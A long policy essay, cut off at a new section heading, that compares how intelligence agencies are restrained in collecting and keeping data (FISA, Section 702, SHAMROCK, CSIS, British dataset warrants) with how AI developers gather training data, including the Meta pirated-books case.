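# Limits on data collection: what intelligence oversight teaches about AI training data

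## What intelligence oversight restrains and what training data is

Intelligence oversight is the system of laws, courts, committees and inspectors that limits what a government's intelligence agencies may collect about people and what they may do with it. Most oversight in the United States dates from the 1970s, when congressional investigators, most notably the Church Committee, found that agencies had spied on citizens for political purposes. Training data is the text, images, code and other material that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, collect enormous amounts of it, and most of the people who created it have never dealt with these companies.

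Intelligence agencies and AI developers both hold large stores of other people's words, and both tend to want more. Legislatures and courts have restrained the agencies for some fifty years, with mixed results, but have only begun to restrain developers. Judging whether the same restraints could work for developers requires knowing what each kind of organisation does with information once it has it.

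### How a message passes through an agency

Suppose a shipping clerk in Lisbon knows something about arms smuggling and emails his sister in Chicago about it and about their mother's health. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, wants to read his email. The rules depend on who he is and where the NSA gets the message.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) sets the general rule for surveillance on American soil. The government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the account or line to be monitored. It makes that case to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, which consists of eleven federal district judges designated by the Chief Justice. They sit in secret and usually hear only from the government.

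The clerk is probably nobody's agent, so an individual order would be hard to get. But his email provider is American, and Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 for such cases. Its requirements are much looser than those for an individual order. The target must be a foreigner, reasonably believed to be abroad, and likely to have or receive foreign intelligence. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification listing the categories of intelligence they want, along with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the communications collected. The judges rule on the categories and rules, but agency staff choose the individual targets. The statute lapsed in June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection can continue until the court's last yearly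 approval, given in March, expires.

The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence puts the number of targets in 2025 at 349,823 under Section 702 and 606 under individual FISA orders.

Acquisition under Section 702 starts with a proposal to target the clerk, which three trained NSA analysts review, according to the agencies' own booklet, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. The government then serves a directive on the email company, which must hand over his messages or contest the directive before the FISA Court. The messages it hands over include his sister's emails to him. Nobody targeted her, and Section 702 forbids targeting her, but the agency now holds her emails. This is called incidental collection, and the agencies say they have not been able to devise an accurate estimate of its extent.

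Bulk collection means gathering data about many people without selecting each of them as a target. The NSA did this when it collected Americans' daily call records from telephone companies, in a programme that journalists exposed in 2013 and that has since ended. ODNI says that neither Section 702 nor individual FISA orders permit bulk collection. That correctly describes the rules, but targeted collection can still take in the communications of many other people, because each of the 349,823 targets has correspondents.

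If the clerk had used a Portuguese provider and the NSA had taken his mail from a cable abroad, no court would have been involved. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs that kind of collection. It rests on the president's own constitutional powers. As the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, points out in *Executive Order 12333*, the order has no requirement of court approval or probable cause comparable to FISA's. The Attorney General approves the procedures instead. Jaycox (2021) describes the order as the authority for most of the NSA's signals intelligence, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has noted that Congress and the public have debated it much less than domestic surveillance.

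The agency then stores the message. Minimisation rules limit how long the agency may keep it, who may see it and what may be shared outside the agency. Under Section 702, only staff trained in those rules have access, and the agency must delete unreviewed material after a set period.

An analyst finds the message by running a query, a search of the stored data by name, number or address. The agencies regard a query as a modest step because it collects nothing new. A query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, and extra rules apply if the search term belongs to an American. The FBI used 7,413 such terms in 2025, and the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724.

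American courts disagree on whether searching for the sister's address is a fresh intrusion on her. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) traces the dispute. A federal appeals court held that the government needs no warrant to collect an American's emails incidentally, but that a later query for that American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. In February 2025 a trial court in New York went further and held that such a query presumptively requires a warrant. The FISA Court had held the opposite in 2024.

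The last stage is sharing. If the NSA reports on the smuggling to other agencies, it will normally replace the sister's name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. person", a practice called masking. A recipient who shows a need to know can ask for the name. The NSA revealed 24,487 American identities in this way in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign attempts to break into critical infrastructure, so the figure is a poor measure of how often officials ask about individuals.

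### Who has a say, and at which stage

The FISA Court's main role is to approve, in advance, the rules for all four stages under Section 702. It does not normally see individual targets or queries beforehand. The government reports every violation it identifies to the court, which can limit or end the government's use of Section 702. The executive branch does the day-to-day checking. Justice Department lawyers review every targeting decision and, at least every two months, join ODNI staff in visiting each agency that holds the raw data.

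Each agency also has an inspector general, an internal official with the power to audit and investigate. In *Information Oversight*, Brenner (2004), then the NSA's inspector general, judged his own office's work to be the most intense and effective oversight of the agency within the executive branch. He had a staff of more than 60 and authority over nearly every activity, from interception to dissemination.

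The Senate set up an intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same a year later. The committees shape the law, examine the agencies' procedures and receive reports of violations, but they do not approve individual operations. For the most sensitive matters, Brenner explains, the executive may brief only the chairman and the senior opposition member of each committee.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes from outside the agencies and publishes its findings. It can advise at any stage but cannot halt collection. Its independence is in dispute. President Trump fired two of its members without cause, and *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, November 2026) argues that the courts should protect the board.

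Britain relies more on approving individual warrants. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether to issue a warrant and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision, an arrangement known as the double lock. It covers more than acquisition, since an agency generally needs a warrant to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset, which contains information about many people, most of them of no intelligence interest. Warrants for bulk powers also state the purposes for which staff may search the material, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors later check how staff used it.

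### How a document passes through a developer

Suppose a nurse publishes an essay about night shifts on her own website. The essay can reach a frontier developer in several ways. It may be copied by a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. The crawler may belong to the developer or to an organisation such as Common Crawl that gathers web pages for others to use. If a magazine reprints the essay, the developer may license the magazine's archive. The developer may also buy a collection that contains the essay from a data vendor. Or a reader may paste the essay into a chatbot, and some developers train on what users type and upload where their terms allow it.

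Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, describe this as a supply chain that runs from producers and aggregators to model developers, vendors and evaluators. The company that trains on the essay may therefore never have had contact with the website or the nurse.

Next the developer filters the data. Software strips out menus and advertisements, drops duplicates and spam, and scores pages for quality. Developers may also remove harmful material, but this is difficult. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of racist text, which a developer might want to remove even though a model may need some in its training data to recognise racism.

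The next step is pre-training. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token the nurse wrote. The error is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The developer repeats this process over trillions of tokens, of which perhaps two thousand come from the essay.

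Fine-tuning comes next and uses much smaller sets of material chosen for a purpose, such as example answers that specialists write for the developer or ratings of the model's replies. Specialised vendors supply much of this material. Some products also look up outside documents while answering a question, so the essay could reach the model again at that stage without further training.

Training produces a file of weights, in which the essay has no separate place. The model may be able to reproduce passages from the essay, an ability called memorisation, or the essay may have left no detectable trace. If the developer later deletes its copy of the essay, the weights do not change.

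### What the two have in common

Brenner wrote that intelligence is "a regulated industry", and that catching illegal eavesdroppers is not so different from catching stockbrokers who trade ahead of their customers. The idea that one industry's oversight methods might work in another therefore predates the current debate about AI. Intelligence agencies and AI developers share four features that are relevant to this idea.

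Intelligence agencies and AI developers both work in secret. The FISA Court's ruling of March 2026, on which all current Section 702 collection depends, was still unpublished in late November. According to Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, the legal deadline for its release had passed on 13 September, and a senator had said that the court found major compliance problems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for the text on 24 November. AI developers keep their datasets from competitors and from people who might sue. Hausenloy and colleagues cite growing secrecy around training as one reason the data has had so little regulatory attention. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that this kind of secrecy has come to be accepted as both commercially rational and ethically defensible, and that oversight should be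 designed to assume it will persist.

Overseeing training data is also technically difficult, so access alone may not be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes proprietary secrecy, which disclosure can fix, from the opacity of systems more capable than their overseers, which it can't. Disclosure could in principle end the secrecy around a dataset by letting an inspector open it, but no inspector can read trillions of words, and a list of sources reveals little about what a model learned from them.

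Overseers therefore rely on the agencies and companies they oversee for their facts. The FISA Court learns of violations largely because the government reports them, and Congress has had to legislate on incidental collection without knowing how much of it occurs. Outsiders who want to know what data went into a model have usually had to depend on what the developer chose to disclose. Datasets are also hard to find independently. Computing power needs data centres that are visible from the road, but data, as Hausenloy and colleagues observe, can be stored on hard drives and moved through covert channels.

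Finally, an item's value usually becomes clear only after it is collected. ODNI defends queries about Americans partly by arguing that analysts often run them as a first step, before they could show probable cause. The value of training data is even harder to judge, because some of a model's abilities may not trace back to particular examples. A developer therefore often cannot say, even afterwards, whether the nurse's essay was worth collecting.

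### Where they differ

An agency can use the force of the state to compel an email company to hand over the clerk's messages, and the FISA Court can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply. A developer has no such power, and instead copies what is publicly reachable or relies on contracts and terms of service. The main laws that concern it are copyright and data protection. In the United States, much depends on whether training counts as fair use, the exception that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

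Agencies and developers also differ in their interest in the individual. An agency may want to know about the clerk, and what it learns can lead to a prosecution. The defendant in the New York case, whose prosecution drew on Section 702 material, first received a 15-year sentence. A developer seldom cares who the nurse is. It wants her sentences, along with everybody else's, for the patterns in them. She can still lose privacy if the model repeats something personal. She can also be harmed as an author if the developer used her work without payment and its product then competes with her. Surveillance law has no real counterpart to that injury.

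Developers also compete with one another in a way that a single country's agencies mostly do not. A company that leaves out a contested archive may lose ground to a rival that uses it. Data is non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves just as much for others, so the first company's restraint does not keep the archive out of other models.

Training data has no equivalent of the FISA Court. No court hears an application before a developer crawls a website or receives regular reports on what the developer did with the pages. Authors can sue in the ordinary courts and data protection regulators can investigate, but in most cases only after the copying, and often after the training.

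## How the wish for capability turns into collection

An intelligence officer takes a small risk by deleting a record, because it might have been the one that mattered, and almost no risk by keeping it. An engineer deciding whether to leave a website out of a training run is in much the same position. Neither can know beforehand how useful an item will be, storage costs very little, and any benefit goes to the organisation that keeps the item. The possible harm falls on the people who wrote the material or appear in it, most of whom do not know that anyone has it.

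Suppose a record costs c to store and has a probability p of proving useful, in which case it would be worth v to the organisation. The organisation gains by keeping it whenever p × v is greater than c. If v is $10 million for a lead that prevents an attack and c is a thousandth of a cent (both invented figures), the record is worth keeping when its chance of being useful is better than one in a trillion. Someone weighing everybody's interests would also count h, the expected harm to the person concerned, and keep the record only if p × v was greater than c + h. But nobody budgets for h, and people can't complain about a record they have never heard of.

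The calculation leaves out one drawback for the collector itself: useless material makes useful material harder to find. An agency that cannot search what it holds has a reason to hold less. Better search tools weaken that reason, as they did at the NSA in the 1960s.

Fear of blame also encourages collection, because ministers blame an agency much more often for missing an attack than for keeping a file it didn't need. A Canadian commission of inquiry wrote in 1981 that a security agency will naturally gather too much, "lest it be faulted by government for not having intelligence when asked". Simon Noël, a judge of Canada's Federal Court, quoted the passage in *Judgment and Reasons* (2016), his ruling on an agency that had done roughly what the commission predicted.

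### SHAMROCK and the watch lists

During the Second World War, American censors saw all international telegrams and gave the relevant foreign ones to military intelligence. The Army wanted to keep receiving them after the war. In August 1945, its representatives asked the three main international telegraph companies for access to foreign governments' messages, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). An official at one of the companies, ITT, refused outright. After Western Union agreed, the Army's representatives returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company refusing. ITT then agreed too. The companies' lawyers advised against taking part, but the executives went ahead on condition that the Attorney General protect them.

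The NSA took over the programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, when the agency was created in 1952. It received copies of millions of telegrams before the programme ended in May 1975. The Committee called SHAMROCK the largest government interception programme affecting Americans.

In the early years, people in authority kept asking whether the arrangement was legal. Defense Secretary James Forrestal reassured company representatives in 1947, his office tried and failed to get Congress to change the law in 1948, and his successor repeated the assurances in 1949. The Church Committee found no later request from the companies for such assurances. Their staff assumed the arrangement had been valid when it was made, and continued it. The NSA's long-serving deputy director believed that no president after Truman had known about it. In 1968 a vice-president of Western Union International found an NSA microfilm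 machine in the company's transmission room, and the NSA courier who collected the film could not say what the arrangement was based on.

Meanwhile the programme had become much more intrusive. For years the telegrams had reached the NSA on microfilm and punched paper tape, and several witnesses told the Committee that there were probably too many to select by content. Then RCA, the third company, began storing its messages on magnetic tape. By 1964 the NSA could sort RCA's telegrams electronically and pick out those of Americans whose names were on its watch lists. ITT changed to magnetic tape at around the same time. Because the companies had modernised their record-keeping, the NSA could now use a programme aimed at foreign governments' coded messages to search the telegrams of American citizens. It never told the companies that it was doing so, and they never asked. In later years NSA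 analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

A watch list was a set of names and phrases that the NSA used to pick messages out of the traffic it intercepted. In the early 1960s other agencies occasionally sent the NSA American names, mainly to follow travel to Cuba and to protect the president. In October 1967 the Army asked the NSA for anything it had on foreign influence over "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official remembered the request as unprecedented. The NSA's director agreed within a day and informed the United States Intelligence Board, the interagency body that set the NSA's general collection requirements. The board left no record of discussing the watch list and never validated the request. In 1969 the NSA formalised the programme under the codename MINARET and told its staff to keep the agency's name off the reports.

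The watch lists differ somewhat from SHAMROCK, since someone did make a decision in 1967. But that decision got little scrutiny, and the list then grew name by name. By 1973, about 1,200 Americans had been on the civil disturbance list at some point. The FBI supplied about 950 of the names, and the NSA added between 50 and 75. A separate list for drug cases contained 450 Americans. The lists were longest in early 1973, when they held 600 American names and 6,000 foreign ones.

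The lists yielded about 2,000 reports for other agencies, roughly a tenth of them based on messages between two Americans. Most of the intercepted messages were personal and innocuous, and the Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the dissidents or control over them. The collection continued despite years of negative results, perhaps because those results could not rule out finding such evidence in the next message.

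Legal doubts at the Justice Department and within the NSA ended the listing of Americans in 1973. SHAMROCK stopped on 15 May 1975, on the Defense Secretary's orders, while Congress was investigating the agencies. The NSA said that the telegrams were no longer a valuable source and that the risk of exposure had grown, reasons that concerned the agency's own interests rather than the people who had sent the telegrams.

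The NSA once destroyed a large collection on its own initiative. Until 1974 it held files on about 75,000 Americans, many opened only because a name had come up in an intercepted message. It concluded that the files were not worth the time, money and storage space. By then CIA employees had been searching them for at least 13 years without NSA supervision. The cost of storage helped persuade the NSA, but it would hardly count against a collection of that size today.

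### Canada's Operational Data Analysis Centre

In 2005, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) thought it was making too little use of its information, and a task force there recommended keeping all data from investigations and warrants for future use. The Operational Data Analysis Centre opened in April 2006 to exploit that data.

Noël describes how CSIS intercepted a target's communications under a court warrant and collected both their content and their metadata, the information about a message other than what it says. Staff then assessed whether each communication was related to a threat. If it wasn't, and was also of no use for a prosecution, defence or foreign affairs, CSIS destroyed the content but kept the metadata indefinitely as "associated data". If the Lisbon shipping clerk had been a CSIS target with a sister in Toronto, CSIS would have destroyed the sister's emails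 about their mother but kept the record that she had sent them. The centre's software could then find links across more data than any human analyst could have worked through.

CSIS informed its minister in 2006. It also intended to inform the Federal Court, whose warrants produced the data, but did not. According to a timeline by the Canadian news site meadowlakeNOW, the agency's public report for 2007–08 mentioned the centre but described its material as data on "subjects of investigation". In December 2011, at the end of a long hearing on other matters, a CSIS lawyer presented a change to the warrants as an attempt to "better the language". The new wording required CSIS to destroy only the "content" of irrelevant communications. The lawyer said that CSIS kept the metadata, but did not mention the centre or explain what it did.

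The committee that reviewed CSIS's work later recommended that CSIS tell the court about the practice in detail. CSIS refused, arguing that the judges had no general power to supervise it. The judges fully understood what was happening only in January 2016, when the committee's annual report became public. By then CSIS had been keeping the data for almost ten years.

Noël ruled in October 2016 that CSIS had breached its duty of candour, the obligation to give the court all the relevant facts when no opponent is present. He also ruled that keeping the associated data was illegal. The statute allows CSIS to collect information "to the extent that it is strictly necessary". The government argued that these words did not apply to collection under a warrant and in any case did not limit retention. It cited the minister responsible for the bill in 1984, who had told Parliament that there was no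 need to restrict the retention of properly collected information. Noël read the whole debate and the reports behind the law, and concluded that the limit covered retention as well.

CSIS defended itself publicly in *Federal Court ruling on the retention of associated data* (2016), saying that it and the Department of Justice had read the statute as permitting retention and had never thought the practice unlawful. *Statement by Public Safety Minister Ralph Goodale* (2016) emphasised that CSIS collects information "with full legal authorization" and announced that the government would not appeal.

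This defence has some merit. Judges had issued the warrants, and Noël accepted that the retained data had produced some useful leads. He also declined to limit how CSIS analysed information it was entitled to keep. But because some collection is incidental, an agency that may keep whatever it lawfully collects will accumulate records on people it had no reason to investigate. The defence also doesn't excuse CSIS for failing to inform the judges, when it had recognised in 2006 that they ought to know.

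The ruling left the data in place. Noël considered ordering its destruction but was unsure he had the power, and neither side had argued the point. In *CSIS Director statement regarding decision of the Federal Court*, Coulombe (2016) announced that the agency had stopped all access to and analysis of the data while it studied the decision.

Parliament then created a lawful route for similar collections in the National Security Act, 2017, which became law in 2019. The act covers datasets of personal information that do not directly and immediately relate to a threat, the kind of material the old statute had not let CSIS keep. For datasets mainly about Canadians, the minister defines the permitted classes and an independent Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve them. CSIS then has a limited time to evaluate a dataset, and needs the Federal Court's authorisation to keep it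 longer. Staff may search it only as far as strictly necessary. Parliament lengthened the time limits in 2024. The court's ruling therefore led to both more outside control over datasets and wider legal authority to hold them.

### What more text is worth to a developer

For some years AI developers had something that intelligence agencies lack, a formula for the value of more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which estimated how a model's average prediction error L depends on its number of weights N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

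L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third, B/D^β, shrinks as the dataset grows. Hoffmann and colleagues put B at about 411 and β at 0.28, so the data term is about 0.179 with one trillion tokens and 0.148 with two trillion. Doubling the data cuts the term by about 18 per cent and the average error by 0.031, which raises the probability the model gives to the correct next token by roughly 3 per cent on average. Another doubling, to four trillion tokens, again cuts the term by 18 per cent but lowers the error by only 0.026, and it takes two trillion new tokens rather than one trillion.

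The constants turned out to be unreliable. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the original paper's charts, fitted the formula again, and got a B of about 2,085 and a β of 0.37. With these values, doubling the data cuts the data term by 22 per cent, but the term is smaller to begin with, so going from one trillion tokens to two lowers the error by only 0.019.

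The formula is now mainly of historical interest. It describes particular models trained on a particular mix of text, and it treats every token as equally good and as new to the model. It still shows why developers came to want ever more text. Returns diminished but never reached zero, and each further improvement of the same proportion required doubling the data. The formula has no term for who wrote the text or whether they agreed to its use.

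Public text has since become scarce relative to the computing power available to train on it. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, published in September 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues matched their baseline with about a fifth of the data by repeating the data, keeping the model from fitting it too closely and combining several models. They worked with only 200 million tokens, so the saving may differ for a frontier model.

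Synthetic data, which is written by models, can also extend the supply of training data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Feiyang Kang and colleagues, tested this by training more than a thousand models. With large datasets, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds natural text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Rephrased text alone did not give this speed-up. The best mixture was still mostly human writing, and its synthetic part was rephrased from human text.

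Developers have also turned to material that was never on the public web. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on people's chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. For those who allowed it, the company extended storage from 30 days to five years. In January 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real documents from their past and current jobs, after removing confidential details, so that it could compare its AI agents with human professionals. The files were for testing, but the request shows how much a developer may now value ordinary office work. The contractors' employers may know as little about the uploads as the telegraph customers did about the copying of their messages. British intelligence agencies also want training data, and have sought easier access to bulk personal datasets partly to train their own models.

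### How Meta came to use pirated books

Outsiders rarely see a developer decide what to collect, but Kadrey v. Meta, a lawsuit by thirteen authors, documents one such decision in unusual detail. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) sets out the sequence of events, which the two sides largely accept.

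About two thirds of the data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl. But Meta's researchers particularly wanted books, because they are long, consistent and mostly well written, and help a model to handle long stretches of text. One employee wrote that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP". Meta first tried to buy the rights, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Licensing proved difficult because individual authors usually held the relevant rights and no organisation could license them collectively. Some publishers apparently did not reply, and only one proposed a price.

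In October 2022, Meta downloaded Library Genesis, or LibGen, a "shadow library" that offers books free of charge whether or not they are in copyright. Meta wanted to test whether such books improved its model and, if they did, planned to license them or similar works. In spring 2023, with no licences agreed, staff took the matter to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. It then checked the collection against publishers' catalogues, found that it already had most of what certain publishers could have licensed, and gave up on licensing. In early 2024 it downloaded Anna's Archive, a larger compilation of shadow libraries. The downloads included at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen plaintiffs.

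Pritt, the authors' lawyer, dates the pause in licensing to 7 April 2023 in a letter to the judge (*Kadrey, et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2025). The letter also quotes an internal Meta memo that called LibGen "a dataset we know to be pirated" and recorded that it was approved for Llama 3 after the question had gone to Zuckerberg. The letter presents one side's case, and much of the surrounding evidence is blacked out, but the quoted memo makes it hard to argue that Meta didn't know LibGen was pirated.

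Meta's test download resembles the metadata that CSIS kept, because both organisations acquired material for a limited purpose and found a larger use for it once it was on their own computers. Having the books also changed Meta's bargaining position, because a licence would now have bought permission for files it already possessed. But Meta's staff identified the problem and took it to the top of the company, which approved the use, whereas the NSA drifted into searching Americans' telegrams. Internal approval is a weak safeguard if the person at the top wants the data as much as the engineers do.

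Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the claim about training because the authors suing the company had made the wrong arguments and presented no evidence that Llama would flood the market for their books. He added that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. A separate dispute continues over whether Meta also distributed books to other people while downloading them. In March 2026, Chhabria let the authors add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement (Whitford, 2026, *US judge 'reluctantly' allows new infringement claim in authors' AI case*).

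Authors brought a similar case against Anthropic, Bartz v. Anthropic, over pirated books. Meta also faces a suit from film owners who allege that it downloaded their films through file-sharing networks to train video models. Lee (2026), in *Order Denying Meta's motion to dismiss*, allowed that case to proceed, which means only that the allegations would support a claim if proven.

### Whether quality has replaced volume

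A developer might reply that developers no longer seek sheer volume and that data quality is what matters now, and there is solid evidence for part of this. In 2023 Microsoft researchers trained a small programming model, phi-1, on about seven billion tokens of textbook-like material, and it rivalled much larger models at writing short programs. In 2024 Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, filtered a web collection of 15 trillion tokens down to 1.3 trillion with educational value. Models trained on the filtered text did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the unfiltered text.

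But Penedo and colleagues needed 15 trillion tokens to find their 1.3 trillion. A filter reduces what goes into training but not the amount collected, and a stricter filter needs a larger pool to produce the same quantity of good text. A developer that wants quality also has more reason to seek out professionally edited books, expert answers and internal company documents, whose owners are the most likely to object. Meta wanted LibGen because books were better than web pages. Developers can also pursue both quality and volume. Both sides' experts in Kadrey agreed that models improve with more high-quality material, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that a whole book improves a model more than half of one.

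The argument about quality weakens any claim that a developer needs all the data it can reach. If most web text adds little, the developer would lose little by leaving out much of it, and could reasonably be required to explain why it needs a particular source. If some books are especially valuable, the developer has a reason to pay for them. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that copyright rulings against developers would stop the technology, because companies that expect to earn billions from it would find a way to compensate authors. His reasoning is most persuasive for a company like Meta, which projected revenue of at least $460 billion from generative AI over ten years. A small developer or a university laboratory might have to do without the books.

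## Permission before data is kept or used

Prior approval requires an organisation to explain why it needs particular data before it collects, keeps or uses it, and gives someone else the power to refuse. Refusal is least disruptive at that point, because nobody has yet read the data or trained a model on it. But the person deciding usually knows only what the applicant has chosen to disclose.

### What the judge sees

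An application for an individual FISA order covers one target. A federal officer swears to the facts that support probable cause and explains how the agency will handle information it collects about other people. A senior official certifies that foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the surveillance and that ordinary investigation could not reasonably obtain that intelligence. The Attorney General must approve the application before it goes to the FISA Court. The judge decides independently whether there is probable cause but largely defers to the certification. The judge may reject the certification only if the target is American and the certification is clearly wrong. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, after which the government must apply again.

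A judge reviewing a Section 702 certification does not see the targets' names. The judge decides whether the targeting rules are reasonably designed to limit collection to foreigners abroad, whether the rules for handling and querying the results meet the statute's requirements, and whether the arrangement as a whole is consistent with the Fourth Amendment. In 2025, the agencies had about 577 Section 702 targets for every target of an individual order, so the court gave its closest attention to a very small share of the people under surveillance.

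Reviewing a whole programme lets a judge see patterns that no single warrant would reveal. In 2011 the government told the court that the NSA received some internet traffic in bundles, so collecting one message connected with a target could also bring in unrelated messages. Judge John Bates concluded that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, and refused to approve its rules for handling that traffic. The government rewrote the rules, and he approved them within two months. But judges had already been approving the programme for about three years without knowing the extent of the problem. A single ruling can also authorise an enormous collection, as when the court approved the bulk collection of telephone records in 2006.

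### What approval rates can show

The FISA Court turns down very few applications, and critics often call it a rubber stamp. Between 1979 and 2012 the government reported almost 34,000 applications and about a dozen refusals.

Those totals left out most of what happens before a formal application. Government lawyers usually send the court a draft about a week ahead. The court's legal staff question them about it, and the government may then rewrite the draft or abandon it. Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge at the time, told senators in 2013 that over three months the court's intervention had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters. The federal courts' administrative office has since published fuller statistics. For 2018 it counted 1,318 applications. The judges granted 985 as proposed (about three in four), modified 261, refused 42 in part and refused 30 outright.

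British judges also refuse few applications. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) employs the Judicial Commissioners, whose approval is the second half of the double lock. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), they approved 158 of 159 applications for bulk personal dataset warrants, and refused 13 applications in total, across all kinds. They asked for more information in another 93 cases, and approved most of them after the applicant supplied it or revised the application.

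Refusals are a particularly poor guide to how IPCO handles requests for communications data, such as records of who called whom. Its staff, rather than the judges, decide most of these requests. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions and rejected 65 requests, but sent back 29,129, about one in eleven, for more work.

Both strict and lax review can produce a high approval rate. Suppose one agency's lawyers discard 40 of every 100 proposals because they expect the judge to refuse them, and the judge then refuses one of the remaining 60. At another agency, the lawyers submit all 100, and the judge approves 98 without reading them closely. Both judges approve about 98 per cent of what they receive, but review prevents 41 bad proposals at the first agency and at most two at the second.

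IPCO's Judicial Commissioners considered more than 7,000 applications in 2024. IPCO now has 13 commissioners, who each work 80 days a year for it. At that staffing level, each would have to consider about seven applications per working day, even if they did no inspection work.

The best evidence comes from checking approved applications against the underlying files. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, did this for four approved applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and found 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier been an approved contact of another American agency and had given it information about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. No judge could have discovered that from the application. Horowitz later examined 29 other applications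 and reported more than 400 failures to follow the FBI's rules for documenting its factual claims. The Justice Department judged very few of the errors in those applications to be material, so most of the orders may well have been sound, but the judges who signed them could not tell which were not.

### British warrants for datasets

Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act applies to Britain's three intelligence agencies: MI5, which works mainly at home, MI6, which works abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. They need a warrant to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset, but Part 7 does not govern how they acquire one. The code of practice *Bulk personal datasets* (2025) gives an agency three months after acquiring a dataset to work out what it contains and whether to keep it, or six months if the data was created outside Britain. The agency may not use the data in its investigations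 during that time.

A warrant can be a class warrant, which covers every dataset that fits a description, such as a type of travel record, or a specific warrant, which covers one dataset. The minister and the Judicial Commissioner must both accept that keeping the data is necessary for a purpose such as national security or combating serious crime, and that the intrusion is proportionate to what the agency hopes to achieve. They must also consider whether less intrusive means would do. A class warrant can't cover datasets that include health records or certain other private information, or that consist largely of sensitive personal data. Staff therefore have to search each dataset for such material, often by hand, before they know which warrant to seek.

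The agencies have used these datasets as training data. *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023), which the government commissioned from a barrister and member of the House of Lords, describes a language-search model that GCHQ's researchers built from them. The model searches other material for key words in English and a foreign language at the same time, so analysts can sort documents they cannot read. MI5 told Anderson that datasets could also help it train software to recognise firearms in images. He adds that agencies building models are interested in the structure of a whole dataset and do not look for individuals in it. A frontier developer could say the same about training on the nurse's essay on night shifts.

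Anderson's team spent long periods at all three agencies and found the system cumbersome. Adding a dataset to an existing class warrant could be quick. But when MI5 needed a new warrant between 2018 and 2023, the median time from identifying the dataset to getting the judge's approval was more than three months.

Such delays matter because researchers train models by trial and error and often want to replace one dataset with another. Waiting for a warrant could lead them to train on too little data or finish a model after it had lost its advantage. Their commercial partners could use the same public datasets immediately. The agencies told Anderson that talented data scientists, who are hard to recruit, were baffled at having to spend months obtaining warrants for standard open-source training data.

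The judges caused little of this delay. The agencies described the double lock as "reasonably efficient", and Anderson ranked it the least problematic of the five difficulties they raised. Most of the work came before and after it. Staff had to search datasets for protected material, store them on specially secured systems, and record a justification for examining them, often by copying out the same reasons repeatedly. The search was hardest for large, unstructured collections. Anderson gave the example of text from billions of web pages, which is a standard source of training data. He doubted anyone could examine it thoroughly enough to find all the protected material.

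This evidence warrants some caution because it came from agencies that wanted lighter rules, and much of the detail is secret. Anderson says his team verified many of the problems against real operations. But MI5 expected administrative changes alone to halve the time to get a warrant, which implies that its own procedures, not the Act, accounted for much of the three months.

### Data with little expectation of privacy

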